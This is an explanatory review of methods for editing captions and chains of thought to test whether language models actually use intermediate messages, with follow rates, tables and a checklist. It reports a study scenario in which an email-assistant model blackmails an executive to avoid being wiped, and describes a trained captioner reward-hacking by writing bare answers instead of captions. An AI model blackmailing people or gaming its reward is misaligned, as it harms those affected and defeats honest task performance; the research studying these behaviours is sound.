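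The usual check, which removes features without retraining the model, can make a bad importance ranking look good. Researchers demonstrated this on a small artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information. They ranked the features exactly backwards, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, removing the "most important" features still lowered accuracy quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

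Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one they set out to explain. Accuracy may also not drop until every copy of a redundant piece of information is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that the method persistently favours blurry importance maps.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, shared the worry but thought the argument needed to be stronger. For a single trained model, they say, confidence clearly fell because someone replaced the features. The claim that the model would have coped if it had seen such inputs in training is about a different model.

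Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a list of important words to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the model never learned from data how to handle inputs unlike any in its training, so its output on them depends heavily on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. An explanation built from those outputs therefore doesn't mean what people think it means. Hase and colleagues call this "social misalignment", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

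One example is a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces the word with a placeholder token and compares the outputs. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary, yet every importance score depends on that output.

One solution is to train the model on each text twice, once whole and once with most of the words removed, keeping the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also lowered a score that measures how far the model's confidence falls when the important words are removed. For explanations found by random search, that score dropped by as much as 24 points. Those explanations had scored well partly because texts with missing words were unfamiliar to the model.

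The reply to Hooker and colleagues also applies to edited messages. If the language model answers "red" when the caption says "blue", that is a fact about the model, and the dispute is over what people may conclude from it. The remedies are harder to transfer. Training with the original label teaches a model to cope with missing words, but an edited caption makes a new claim. Training the receiver to answer "red" when the caption says "blue" would teach it to ignore captions. Training it to answer "blue" would teach it to follow them, as Somov and colleagues attempted with DPO. Either kind of training would change the behaviour that the test is meant to measure, so a tester who wants to study an existing receiver has to make the edits more natural instead.

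### Resampling instead of writing by hand

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited chains of thought, where one model is both sender and receiver. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text given the text before it, and off-policy if not.

In their main scenario, the model is a company's email assistant. It learns from the inbox that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe it, and in some runs it decides to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this: expressions of doubt or ethical concern, pauses, possible consequences, alternatives, and questions about the current approach. They did the same for runs that led to whistleblowing.

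The sentences came from four sources. Some were handwritten, some came from other models' reasoning, and some came from the same model's reasoning in other runs. The fourth source was on-policy resampling, which meant stopping the reasoning at the chosen point, having the model write a batch of possible next sentences, and keeping those closest to the intended meaning. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while an on-policy one was "However, that's speculative."

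The first three kinds of sentence mostly left the final rate of blackmail or whistleblowing close to where it was. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, cutting the rate by up to 100% in some cases. The researchers also checked whether the text just after the insertion ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it, or changed plan:

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
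|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones. But in the blackmail case, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only about three percentage points more often than handwritten ones, so most of the difference in outcomes must have developed later in the reasoning.

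It's not entirely clear that naturalness explains the result. The text before the insertion was the same for every kind of sentence, so any difference must come from the sentences themselves. Resampled sentences may work better partly because their content is more relevant. For example, "that's speculative" is a more pointed objection to a particular plan than "I'm not sure". In a further test, an agent chose sentences with access to the model's word probabilities, but these were still less effective than resampled ones, which suggests that a sentence needs to be more than probable.

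The local pattern was different in maths. On problems from the MATH dataset, the model ignored handwritten sentences 9.2% of the time and resampled ones 32.3% of the time. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. If so, hand edits may be less of a problem for rubrics and code traces than for open-ended plans, but nobody has run this comparison on them.

Resampling also helps with deletions. A model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed away. When they measured each sentence's importance by resampling once, all categories of sentence looked about equally important. When they compared only runs in which the idea never returned, sentences that laid out a plan stood out, and sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail.

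### The same step can look used or unused

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found that results depended even more strongly on the method. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, 256 sums of two three-digit numbers with written working in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the working starts with 111 and adds 400, then 30, then 5. The researchers changed a digit, so that "511 + 30" became "611 + 30", and checked whether the model wrote 641 next, as the edit implies, or the original 541. Averaged over the steps they tested, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum into its answer, it used the edited number about half the time.

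These figures suggest that the written steps are often just for show. But when the researchers let the model continue writing after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations that they labelled by hand. It may therefore have treated an edited step differently from a normal one. To test this, they controlled the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier word or number. For the step that adds the tens, the follow rate was:

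- 21.1% with the edit alone
- 73.3% with the edit and attention patterns copied from unedited runs
- 14.7% with the edit and attention patterns copied from other edited runs

The model apparently relied less on the number once it was wrong. The researchers' changes in the model's layers 5 to 19 mostly carried through to the next number, while changes in earlier and later layers mostly didn't.

The true rate for ordinary runs may differ from 73.3%, because forcing an attention pattern on a model is also unnatural. Kang and colleagues warn that interventions on a model's internals can activate pathways it doesn't normally use. The effect was less clear for most other steps, and the model could probably do such easy sums without writing out any steps. Still, a low follow rate after a text edit is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the same step when the step is correct.

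Other models may react at a different point. When Han and colleagues inserted flawed arguments, the gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often stopped following the argument where the inserted text ended, while the Qwen and R1 families more often did so later, between their own new reasoning and their final explanation or answer.

### Do models recognise text they did not write?

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, as if the model had written it, and measured detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked, answers that the text isn't its own. Resistance means that its final choice differs from the option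 the inserted text argued for.

Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the texts that opposed its preference, depending on how the researchers inserted them, and never disowned its own text. It resisted inserted reasoning 48.6% of the time. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models (0.08). When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but did not consistently resist it more. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

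*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker detection in four open models working on exam questions. The models did only slightly better than chance when warned that their reasoning might have changed, and no better than chance without a warning. Often they couldn't even tell that the second half of their reasoning was missing. They were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. When told that there was an extra, irrelevant step, they located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step.

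The two studies used different models and very different edits, so their results don't really conflict. In both, models rarely objected without prompting. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation containing replaced turns, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on them. A tester can't assume that an edit seemed natural because the receiver didn't object. Asking models to object has side effects, since a warning raised resistance and false alarms as well as detection. The stronger prompts in the rubric tests contained such a warning, so they may have made the models more suspicious as well as more obedient.

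Models can also react to unfamiliar text without reporting it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models are about the next word as they read different texts. Each of five chat models was more certain when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's replies to the same questions. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after inserted text differs from its natural behaviour.

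Most of this evidence concerns a model reading text presented as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes forcing the word "bread" into a model's reply. The model dismissed the word as an accident, but accepted it as intentional once the researchers had planted the concept in its earlier internal activity. The model seems to have compared the text with an earlier intention, and a language model has no earlier intention about a caption that another module wrote. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how their effect behaves when a model's own text alternates with tool outputs and documents. For pipelines with separate modules, a conflict between the edited message and the other evidence is probably a bigger problem than who wrote the message.

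### Five ways to build an edit

| Method | Applied to the red mug | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based swap | Replace "red" with "blue" | Almost none | Can leave contradictions elsewhere in the message |
| Rewriting by another model | Ask a model to rewrite the caption for a blue mug | A model call, plus checking | Adds the rewriter's style and may change other details |
| Borrowed message | Use the caption of another photo, one with a blue mug | Almost none, given recorded runs | Changes many details at once |
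| Resampling the sender | Rerun the captioner on the same photo until it writes "blue" | High if "blue" is rare | Covers only inputs on which the sender wavers |
| Changing the input | Recolour the mug and caption the new photo | An edited input and a sender run | Other details may change, and the caption clashes with the original photo |

Swapping one value for another works well for rubrics and code traces, and it makes it easy to vary how plausible a false value is. Free text usually has to be rewritten instead. *Project Ariadne*, for example, replaces a step of an agent's reasoning with a generated thought that contradicts it, then has the agent redo the later steps. A contradiction is especially conspicuous, so this design is more prone than most to the problems above.

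A borrowed message is fluent and in the sender's own style, but it may describe a different desk and room, and no laptop. If the answer changes, the tester can't be sure the colour caused it. Borrowing is better for testing whether the content of a message matters at all, as Zhang and Emu did with messages from other maths problems. Image crops from random places have a similar use.

Of the five methods, only resampling reliably produces a message that the sender would write for the unaltered input. If the captioner writes "blue" with probability $p$, the tester needs $1/p$ runs on average to get one such caption. That is 20 runs if $p$ is 0.05 and 10,000 if it is 0.0001. Resampling will therefore work for teal mugs and dim photos but not for a bright red mug in daylight. The receiver may also be less certain about unclear photos and so more likely to follow the caption, which means a follow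 rate measured with resampled captions could be too high for clear photos.

Changing the input gives the caption $M_{x'}$ from Pearl's indirect effect. This is the best option when the receiver can't see the original input, because the message then can't clash with it. It can also work when the receiver does see the input, provided the message never mentions what changed. Macar and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, some of which came with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They added this reasoning to a prompt without the hint, one more sentence at a time, and sampled 100 answers at each stage. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they added more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual.

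### Checking edits with a separate model

A rewriter can fail to make the requested change, or make it and break something else. The evaluation of VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials, is designed to catch such errors. VERDICT uses language models to translate a trial's requirements and a patient's record into logical formulas. A solver then determines whether the patient is eligible and which conditions are pivotal, meaning the smallest set that would have to change to reverse the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compares VERDICT with matchers that use a language model throughout, and tests whether those matchers' stated reasons determine their decisions.

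The test begins with a patient whom the matcher has rejected and the reasons it gave. For example, if one reason is that the trial accepts only patients with stage IV cancer, a language model rewrites the record to give the patient stage IV cancer. A separate model checks that the rewrite makes the requested change, adds no new reason for rejection, and is still medically realistic and coherent. The researchers discard the rewrites that fail and run the matcher again on the rest, predicting that it will now accept the patient.

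The matchers changed their decision in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who audited a sample judged only about 80% of the rewrites valid, so some invalid ones pass the checker. If the 80% figure holds for every matcher, the best matcher changed its decision on 56% to 81% of the valid rewrites, depending on how it treated the invalid ones. The worst did so on 8% to 33%, which is poor even at the upper end. VERDICT's own decision is certain to reverse, but only if the changes are made to the logical formulas. If someone rewrites the patient's record in words, the system has to translate it again and may make a mistake.

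These rewrites change the input, so they aren't interface edits, but a tester could check captions or plans the same way. The checker should be a different model from the rewriter, since a model may miss its own mistakes. The tester should also report how many edits the checker discarded, because the edits it keeps may be the easier cases.

When a program can check the edits, it is the better choice. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) uses puzzles about which points in a network can be reached from others, and verifies each edit with an exact search. For each of 345 puzzles, the researchers made one edit that changed the right answer and another that didn't. At the last stage of training, the model scored 96.81% after edits that kept the answer the same and 20.87% after edits that changed it. The high score shows that editing in itself didn't confuse the model, but not that the model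 read the edits, since a model that ignored them would also score well when the answer stayed the same.

### Which edits suit which question

Hand edits are sometimes exactly the right thing to test. A teacher who changes a rubric item is also producing text that the model wouldn't have written. If the school wants to know whether such changes will affect grades, it doesn't matter that they are off-distribution, since the teacher's edits will be too. We can write the follow rate so that it depends explicitly on where the edits come from:

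$$F(q) = E_x\,E_{m^* \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Y_{x,m^*} = C(m^*)\}\big]$$

Here $q(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of edited messages for input $x$, $C(m^*)$ is the predicted effect, and the bracket is 1 when the answer matches the prediction and 0 otherwise. The distribution $q$ should match the edits people make if the goal is to find out whether they can steer a system, and should be close to what the sender writes if the goal is to find out what drove an ordinary run. These two choices can give very different rates for the same receiver, and both rates can be correct.

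Even for steering, a program that flips random rubric items imitates a teacher poorly. Teachers mostly correct mistakes, so their edits should fit the student's answer better than the original rubric did. Somov and colleagues mostly found that models followed deliberate errors more readily than corrections, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models ignored edits mainly because they were implausible. The corrected items were probably harder, but the result suggests that implausible edits don't account for all of the failures in their tests.

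### A checklist for building an edit

1. Decide whether the test is about steering or about ordinary runs, and choose the source of edits to match.
2. List everything that the receiver can see, and look for anything that contradicts the edit.
3. Change every other phrase that depends on the edited detail.
4. Keep the sender's style, length and formatting, including hidden markers. Wang and colleagues found that stray tags left by their testing software changed whether models recognised a message as their own.
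5. Estimate how likely the sender is to write the edited message, for example by resampling it a few dozen times.
6. Have a program or a separate model check each edit, audit a sample by hand, and report how many were discarded.
7. Match the control edits to the real edits in size and method.
8. Build some of the edits in a second way. If the follow rate changes much, report both figures.

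## Editing captions when the answering model cannot see the image

In a caption-only pipeline, the language model receives only the caption and the question. An edited caption therefore can't contradict an image in the model's input, and the image can't affect the answer directly.

The language model cannot see the image, but it reads the question directly. If the answer stays the same after a caption edit, the model may have guessed from the wording of the question, relied on general knowledge, or picked up the old value from another part of the caption. A tester can check each explanation separately.

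### Captioners with and without training

Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, connected existing models without training them to work together. Their pipeline has three steps.

1. A matching model scores each patch of the image for its relevance to the question.
2. A captioner describes 20 patches, drawn at random with better odds for the relevant ones. It repeats this until there are 100 captions.
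3. A text-only model reads the question and the captions and writes an answer.

The question is used only to choose patches and isn't passed to the captioner, so the captioner can't work out the answer and put it in the caption. It also gets no feedback on whether its captions were useful.

*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added that feedback in RAPID, a system that trains a captioner for a separate text-only reasoner.

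1. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, reads the image and the question. Its prompt asks for a relevant description and forbids answering.
2. During training, it writes four captions for each question, and the reasoner answers from each caption alone.
3. A caption earns a reward of 1 if the reasoner's answer is correct and 0 if not. Training makes captions that beat their group's average more likely. The reasoner itself doesn't change.
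4. After training, the captioner can work with other reasoners. The reasoner now receives the caption and a tentative solution, also written by the vision-language model.

On seven benchmarks of visual maths, science and logic, a 7B vision-language model averaged 42.0% alone and 53.2% as part of RAPID. Of that 11.2-point gain, 2.7 points came from training the captioner, 5.5 from using a stronger model for the reasoning, and 3.0 from training the writing of tentative solutions.

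Editing the caption alone may not change the answer, because the reasoner's prompt also instructs it to repeat the tentative solution unless it has enough evidence that the solution is wrong. The image can therefore affect the answer through the tentative solution, without going through the caption. A tester should remove the tentative solution or edit it to match the new caption. Gou and colleagues found a related problem in training. When they gave the reasoner tentative solutions while it was scoring captions, the pipeline reached 49.5%, slightly worse than the 50.5% it reached without caption training. They think the reasoner relied on the solutions and ignored the captions, so the rewards carried little information about caption quality.

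*Clarification as Supervision* (Gkountouras and Titov, 2025) describes a system that is easier to test because its reasoner receives only the question and the caption. During training, the reasoner can request a missing detail, which a frozen copy of the captioner supplies. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if the reasoner made no request and 0.7 if it did, so the captioner learns to include details the reasoner would otherwise request. With a 3B captioner, average accuracy on seven similar benchmarks rose from 39.0% to 43.4%.

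### Four edits and their predictions

One of Tiong and colleagues' examples pairs a photo of a cat on a bed with the question "what pattern is the comforter?" The pipeline answered "houndstooth" when the captions mentioned only the cat, the bed and a laptop, but correctly answered "plaid" when the captions came from the relevant image patches. Suppose a simpler pipeline has a single caption, "a cat on a plaid comforter in front of a laptop", and answers "plaid". A tester can make four edits.

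| Edit | New caption | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the queried attribute | a cat on a striped comforter in front of a laptop | "striped" |
| Delete it | a cat on a comforter in front of a laptop | "plaid" becomes as rare as it is with no caption |
| Change an irrelevant object | a cat on a plaid comforter in front of a book | still "plaid" |
| Paraphrase | in front of a laptop, a cat lies on a comforter with a plaid pattern | still "plaid" |

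The swap measures the follow rate, and the last two edits are controls. Deletion has no single predicted answer because the model may guess, so the prediction is how often the old answer appears across many items. A model that can reply "I don't know" should do so.

It's better to choose a plausible replacement value that the model rarely guesses. This pipeline answered "houndstooth" when it had no information about the pattern. If the tester changed "plaid" to "houndstooth", a model that ignored the caption and guessed could still give the predicted answer.

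Each answer that doesn't change is worth checking. Suppose 30 of 200 swaps leave the answer unchanged. The tester looks up how the model answered those 30 questions with no caption. If 20 of those answers match the ones given after the swap, the model's prior probably outweighed the caption in those cases. The other 10 captions probably contain a second clue to the original answer, unless the model misread the edit.

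### Finding every clue and measuring guesses

Captions often contain more than one clue to the same answer. In the comforter example, the two captions that Tiong and colleagues print contain "plaid" or "plaids" eight times between them, and the full pipeline uses 100 captions. Changing one instance would leave the model with far more evidence for the old answer than for the new one. A search for the word and its variants catches most repeats, but not synonyms such as "tartan". When there are many captions, it may be simplest to drop those that mention the attribute and edit one of the rest to include the new value.

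Other clues follow logically from the edited detail. *Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes a caption for a geometry problem that puts A at (0, 2), B at (2, 2) and O at (1, 1), and describes OC as a vertical line from O to the midpoint of AB. Moving B to (4, 2) to double the length of AB also moves the midpoint to (2, 2), so OC is no longer vertical. The tester has to correct the description of OC too, or the caption will contradict itself.

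Deleting the answer from a caption is a good way to check whether other clues to it remain. If the model still gives that answer more often than it does with no caption, the remaining text probably contains a clue. This isn't always the tester's mistake, since a caption that mentions snow and a frozen lake still supports "winter" without the word itself.

To measure the question-only guess rate, the tester runs the same questions without captions. Tiong and colleagues did this on three collections of questions about images:

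| Benchmark | Accuracy with no captions | Accuracy with 100 captions |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 33.4% | 62.1% |
| OK-VQA | 10.3% | 34.1% |
| GQA | 25.9% | 42.3% |

On VQAv2 and GQA, the model reached more than half of its final accuracy from the question alone. For an edit test, the tester instead needs to know how often, without a caption, the model gives the old answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and how often it gives the replacement.

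In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured guessing in two ways while building a multiple-choice benchmark. First, they had a text-only model answer each question ten times without the image, shuffling the options each time, and discarded questions it answered correctly at a rate above a threshold set slightly higher than chance. This removes questions with predictable answers, but a random guess on a four-option question is still right a quarter of the time. Second, they gave the answering model an empty caption and an option to say it couldn't answer. Qwen2.5-72B, the model they chose for the benchmark, took that option 92.61% of the time.

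The forced test measures what a model can guess, and the second test measures how willing it is to guess. An edit test should measure the guess rate with the same answer format and prompt it uses for the edits, because even a small change in the prompt can affect accuracy. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), telling a text-only model to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 64.78% to 67.14% with the same captions.

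None of the studies in this section ran the full test, with swaps, deletions and both controls, on a caption-only pipeline, though other studies may have. These studies compare accuracy with and without captions, or with captions from different models, but they don't change one detail in a caption and predict the new answer. They therefore provide guess rates and estimates of how much information captions contain, but no follow rates.

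### How much a caption carries

A pipeline could follow every edit and still fail on many questions because its captions leave out the relevant details. CaptionQA measures this loss with 33,027 questions about 657 images, including everyday photos, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robotics. A vision-language model describes each image without seeing the questions, and Qwen2.5-72B answers them from the description. Yang and colleagues also asked several of the vision-language models the same questions with the image in view. The table shows how many percentage points the score falls when the caption replaces the image.

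| Captioning model | Photos | Documents | Shopping | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

Averaged over the four domains, proprietary models lost between 9.2 and 16.4 points and open models between about 11 and 32.4. A model's skill at answering questions about images poorly predicted the size of its loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they could see the image, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen2.5-72B answered from their captions.

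Two features of the design probably make the loss look larger than it is. One model answers from the image and another from the caption, so the difference includes any mistakes Qwen2.5-72B makes when reading a good caption. Yang and colleagues also screened the questions with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepting a question directly if both models gave the intended answer and sending it to human reviewers otherwise. This helps explain why GPT-5 scored close to 98% with the image. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less.

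Longer captions helped only up to a point. Asking for a detailed description instead of a very short one raised the average length from 21 words to 317 and the score by 33.8 points. Asking for a very long description raised the length to 471 words but added only 0.35 points. Giving the captioner a list of aspects to cover made the captions worse, because models tended to fill in the list like a form.

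In CaptionQA, each caption has to support about 50 questions the captioner hasn't seen. Gou and colleagues found that showing the captioner the question helped only after training. Before training, general descriptions led to more correct answers than question-specific ones. After training, the question-specific captions were ahead, with 53.2% against 51.1%.

For simple scenes, a caption can be more useful to a model than the image. In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic images of everyday objects, each in one of four positions. They replaced the images with either the model's own captions or correct captions generated from the program that made the images.

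| Task | Images | Own captions | Correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving location | 44.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Perceiving category | 83.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Attending to a given location | 57.5% | 75.6% | 66.0% |

The model could evidently describe where objects were much better than it could use their locations when answering directly from the images. But the scenes were easy to describe, and the captioning prompt asked for the two attributes that the tasks needed. In the last row, the model got a third of the answers wrong even with complete and correct captions. In an edit test, a model can therefore fail to show the predicted effect because it reasons badly from a caption that it does use.

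*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally, from a similar replacement, that good captions can stand in for images. A text-only reasoner was given captions for a set of visual reasoning problems, and its accuracy rose from 66.1% with a 3B captioner to 75.3% with a 72B one. But the paper does not report the reasoner's accuracy without captions alongside these figures. The captioner also reads the question, so the larger models may have written better descriptions, or they may have solved more of the problems and included the answers.

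### When the captioner writes the answer

A captioner trained on the reasoner's success can take a shortcut by solving the problem itself and writing the answer in the caption, so that the reasoner only has to copy it. The follow rate can't detect this, because if a tester changes the stated answer and the reasoner copies the new one, the pipeline has followed the edit. The caption did determine the answer, but the reasoning took place inside the captioner, where nobody can read it. In Subramanian and colleagues' terms, the pipeline isn't module-wise faithful, because the captioner is doing the reasoner's job.

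Gou and colleagues saw this happen. When they rewarded only correct answers, the share of outputs that contained a valid caption fell rapidly during training. They therefore subtracted a small penalty from the reward when an output led to a correct answer but contained no caption:

$$R = \hat R - 0.1 \times \mathbf{1}\{\hat R = 1 \text{ and there is no caption}\}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the original reward of 1 or 0, and the last term is 1 when the condition holds. The captioner itself, prompted with examples, checks whether its output contains a caption. With this penalty, the share of valid captions stayed above 95% for the first 150 training steps, and average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 53.2%.

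The penalty doesn't completely remove the incentive, because training compares each output with the others in its group. If all four outputs lead to correct answers and one is a bare solution, the bare solution has the lowest reward (0.9) and becomes less likely. On a harder problem, one caption and one bare solution might succeed while two captions fail. The rewards are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, so the bare solution is well above the average of 0.475. Training therefore makes the bare solution more likely on problems where describing the image is least reliable.

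To test the check, Gou and colleagues read 400 outputs from the trained captioner. They classed 381 as valid captions and 19 as bare solutions or otherwise invalid. The check passed 379 of the valid captions and caught 14 of the invalid ones. The five it missed were mostly solutions presented as descriptions. One opened as a description of the image but then calculated the circumference of a circle as 25.12 cm.

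Gou and colleagues conclude that the check is highly accurate, and that five cases in 400 are too few to affect performance. That seems reasonable for accuracy, although missing 5 of the 19 cases it was meant to catch is a high error rate. The audit is less informative about hidden answers because it counted a caption as valid even if it also contained the solution. Some of the 381 may therefore have stated the answer, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

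The check was designed to allow captions that give the answer by describing the image, such as a description of a clock's hands when the question asks what time it shows. With a stricter version that penalised any caption containing part of the solution, average accuracy fell to 51.1%, lower than with no check. It is plausible that penalising such captions reduces accuracy, but the figure needs confirming. The strict check's scores match those of two unrelated training runs in the same paper to the decimal on all seven benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

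The captions also improved. For 100 questions, human annotators compared captions from a 3B model trained with and without this method. They preferred the captions from the model trained with it for 62% of the questions, and those from the other model for 6%.

Miao and colleagues chose the stricter policy. In their system, PRCO, one model alternates between an Observer that writes captions and a Solver that answers. A separate model acts as a leakage checker. It reads the question and the caption, without the image, and judges whether the caption gives the answer away. The Observer's reward is

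$$r = (1 - \text{leak}) \times (\text{share of the Solver's answers that are correct})$$

where leak is 1 if the checker objects and 0 otherwise. A caption with a detected leak therefore earns nothing, however many correct answers it produces.

Removing the checker lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 49.63% to 48.68%. Most of that drop came from WeMath, where the score fell by 6.1 points. The average loss over the other seven benchmarks was about 0.2 points, and scores rose on two of them, so the checker's effect on accuracy is uncertain.

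The two papers, which seem to disagree about banning answers, tested different bans in different setups. PRCO's checker targets captions that give away the answer, whereas RAPID's strict version disallowed any part of a solution. PRCO also isn't a caption-only pipeline, because its Solver works without the image for only the first 40 of 200 training steps. Accuracy can't settle whether captions should contain answers. A pipeline might score higher when the captioner solves the problems, but its captions would still mislead a reader who takes them for the evidence behind the reasoner's answer.

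### Separating evidence from a stated answer

Two edits can show which part of the caption the reasoner uses. Suppose the question asks for a circle's circumference, taking π as 3.14, and the caption is "The circle has a radius of 4 cm. Its circumference is 25.12 cm." The tester first changes the radius and leaves the circumference as it is, then does the reverse.

| Edit | If the reasoner uses the radius | If the reasoner copies the answer |
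|---|---|---|
| Radius becomes 5, stated answer stays 25.12 | 31.4 | 25.12 |
| Radius stays 4, stated answer becomes 31.4 | 25.12 | 31.4 |
| Radius becomes 5, stated answer becomes 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |

A careful tester would normally make the edit in the third row, because it keeps the caption consistent. Here that edit can't distinguish the two kinds of reasoner, since both give the same answer. This test therefore has to break the usual rule of changing every phrase that depends on the edited detail. If the caption includes intermediate steps, the tester should treat them as part of the stated answer, or the reasoner may copy a result from one of them.

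Breaking the rule can mislead the tester. A reasoner that normally copies the stated answer might detect the contradiction and recalculate the answer from the radius, and the tester would wrongly count it as using the evidence. Deletions avoid this problem. The tester removes the stated answer and any working from one version of the caption, and the radius from another. If accuracy collapses without the stated answer, the evidence in the caption wasn't enough for this reasoner. If accuracy holds, the reasoner doesn't need the stated answer, though it may still copy it when it's there. The results are therefore most convincing when the swaps and deletions agree.

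Some captions reveal the answer without stating it. Miao and colleagues give an example question about which of seven models has the highest recognition score in a table. The Observer lists 16 scores and leaves the comparison to the Solver. With the image withheld, a tester could lower the winning score from 39.2 to 30, and the answer should change to the option with 33.1. If the caption had listed only the winner's score, it would not state the answer, but the Observer would already have made the comparison. A tester can check for this by counting how many options the caption describes, and by adding a higher score for a missing option to see whether the answer changes.

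For simple questions about colour or position, the evidence and the answer are the same words. If the captioner describes a shirt as "plaid" and the correct answer is "plaid", no edit can separate the two, and there is no hidden reasoning to find. The paired edits are useful when the reasoner is supposed to calculate, compare or count to reach the answer.

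## Editing captions when the answering model also sees the image

If the language model sees the photo of the red mug as well as the caption, changing "red" to "blue" in the caption makes it contradict the photo. An answer of "blue" means the model followed the caption over the photo, but an answer of "red" doesn't show whether the model uses captions at all.

The follow rate now also depends on the photo. If a mug is small and hard to make out in the background, the model will probably answer with whatever colour the caption gives, but it may not follow the same edit when the mug fills the frame.

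### Which source prevails

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language models on conflicts of this kind. For each of 3,000 questions about everyday photos, documents and maths problems with images, GPT-4o wrote one description that leads to the right answer (matched text) and one that leads to a wrong answer (corrupted text). A third condition used an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The prompt included a warning that the text might contain mistakes.

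Each model answered from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both together. The analysis keeps only the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differ. Let $p_{img}$ be the share of those questions on which the answer from both sources matches the image-only answer, and $p_{txt}$ the share on which it matches the text-only answer. The text preference ratio is

$$TPR = \frac{p_{txt}}{p_{txt} + p_{img}}$$

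This ratio is close to a follow rate, with two differences. Its predicted effect is the answer the same model gives from the text alone, so misreading the text doesn't count as ignoring it. It also excludes answers that match neither source.

The table shows some of the results for corrupted text on VQAv2, the set of everyday photos.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference ratio |
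|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88% | 68.17% | 9.58% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39% | 70.75% | 27.09% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51% | 50.79% | 29.22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82% | 51.55% | 52.42% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 82.96% | 42.87% | 67.56% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45% | 28.69% | 85.52% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B had almost the same ratio with matched text (86.3%) as with corrupted text (85.5%), so it evidently did little to check the text against the photo. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B had similar ratios, but corrupted text lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by about 35 points and GPT-4o's by only 8. This may be partly because the ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, which can also be wrong.

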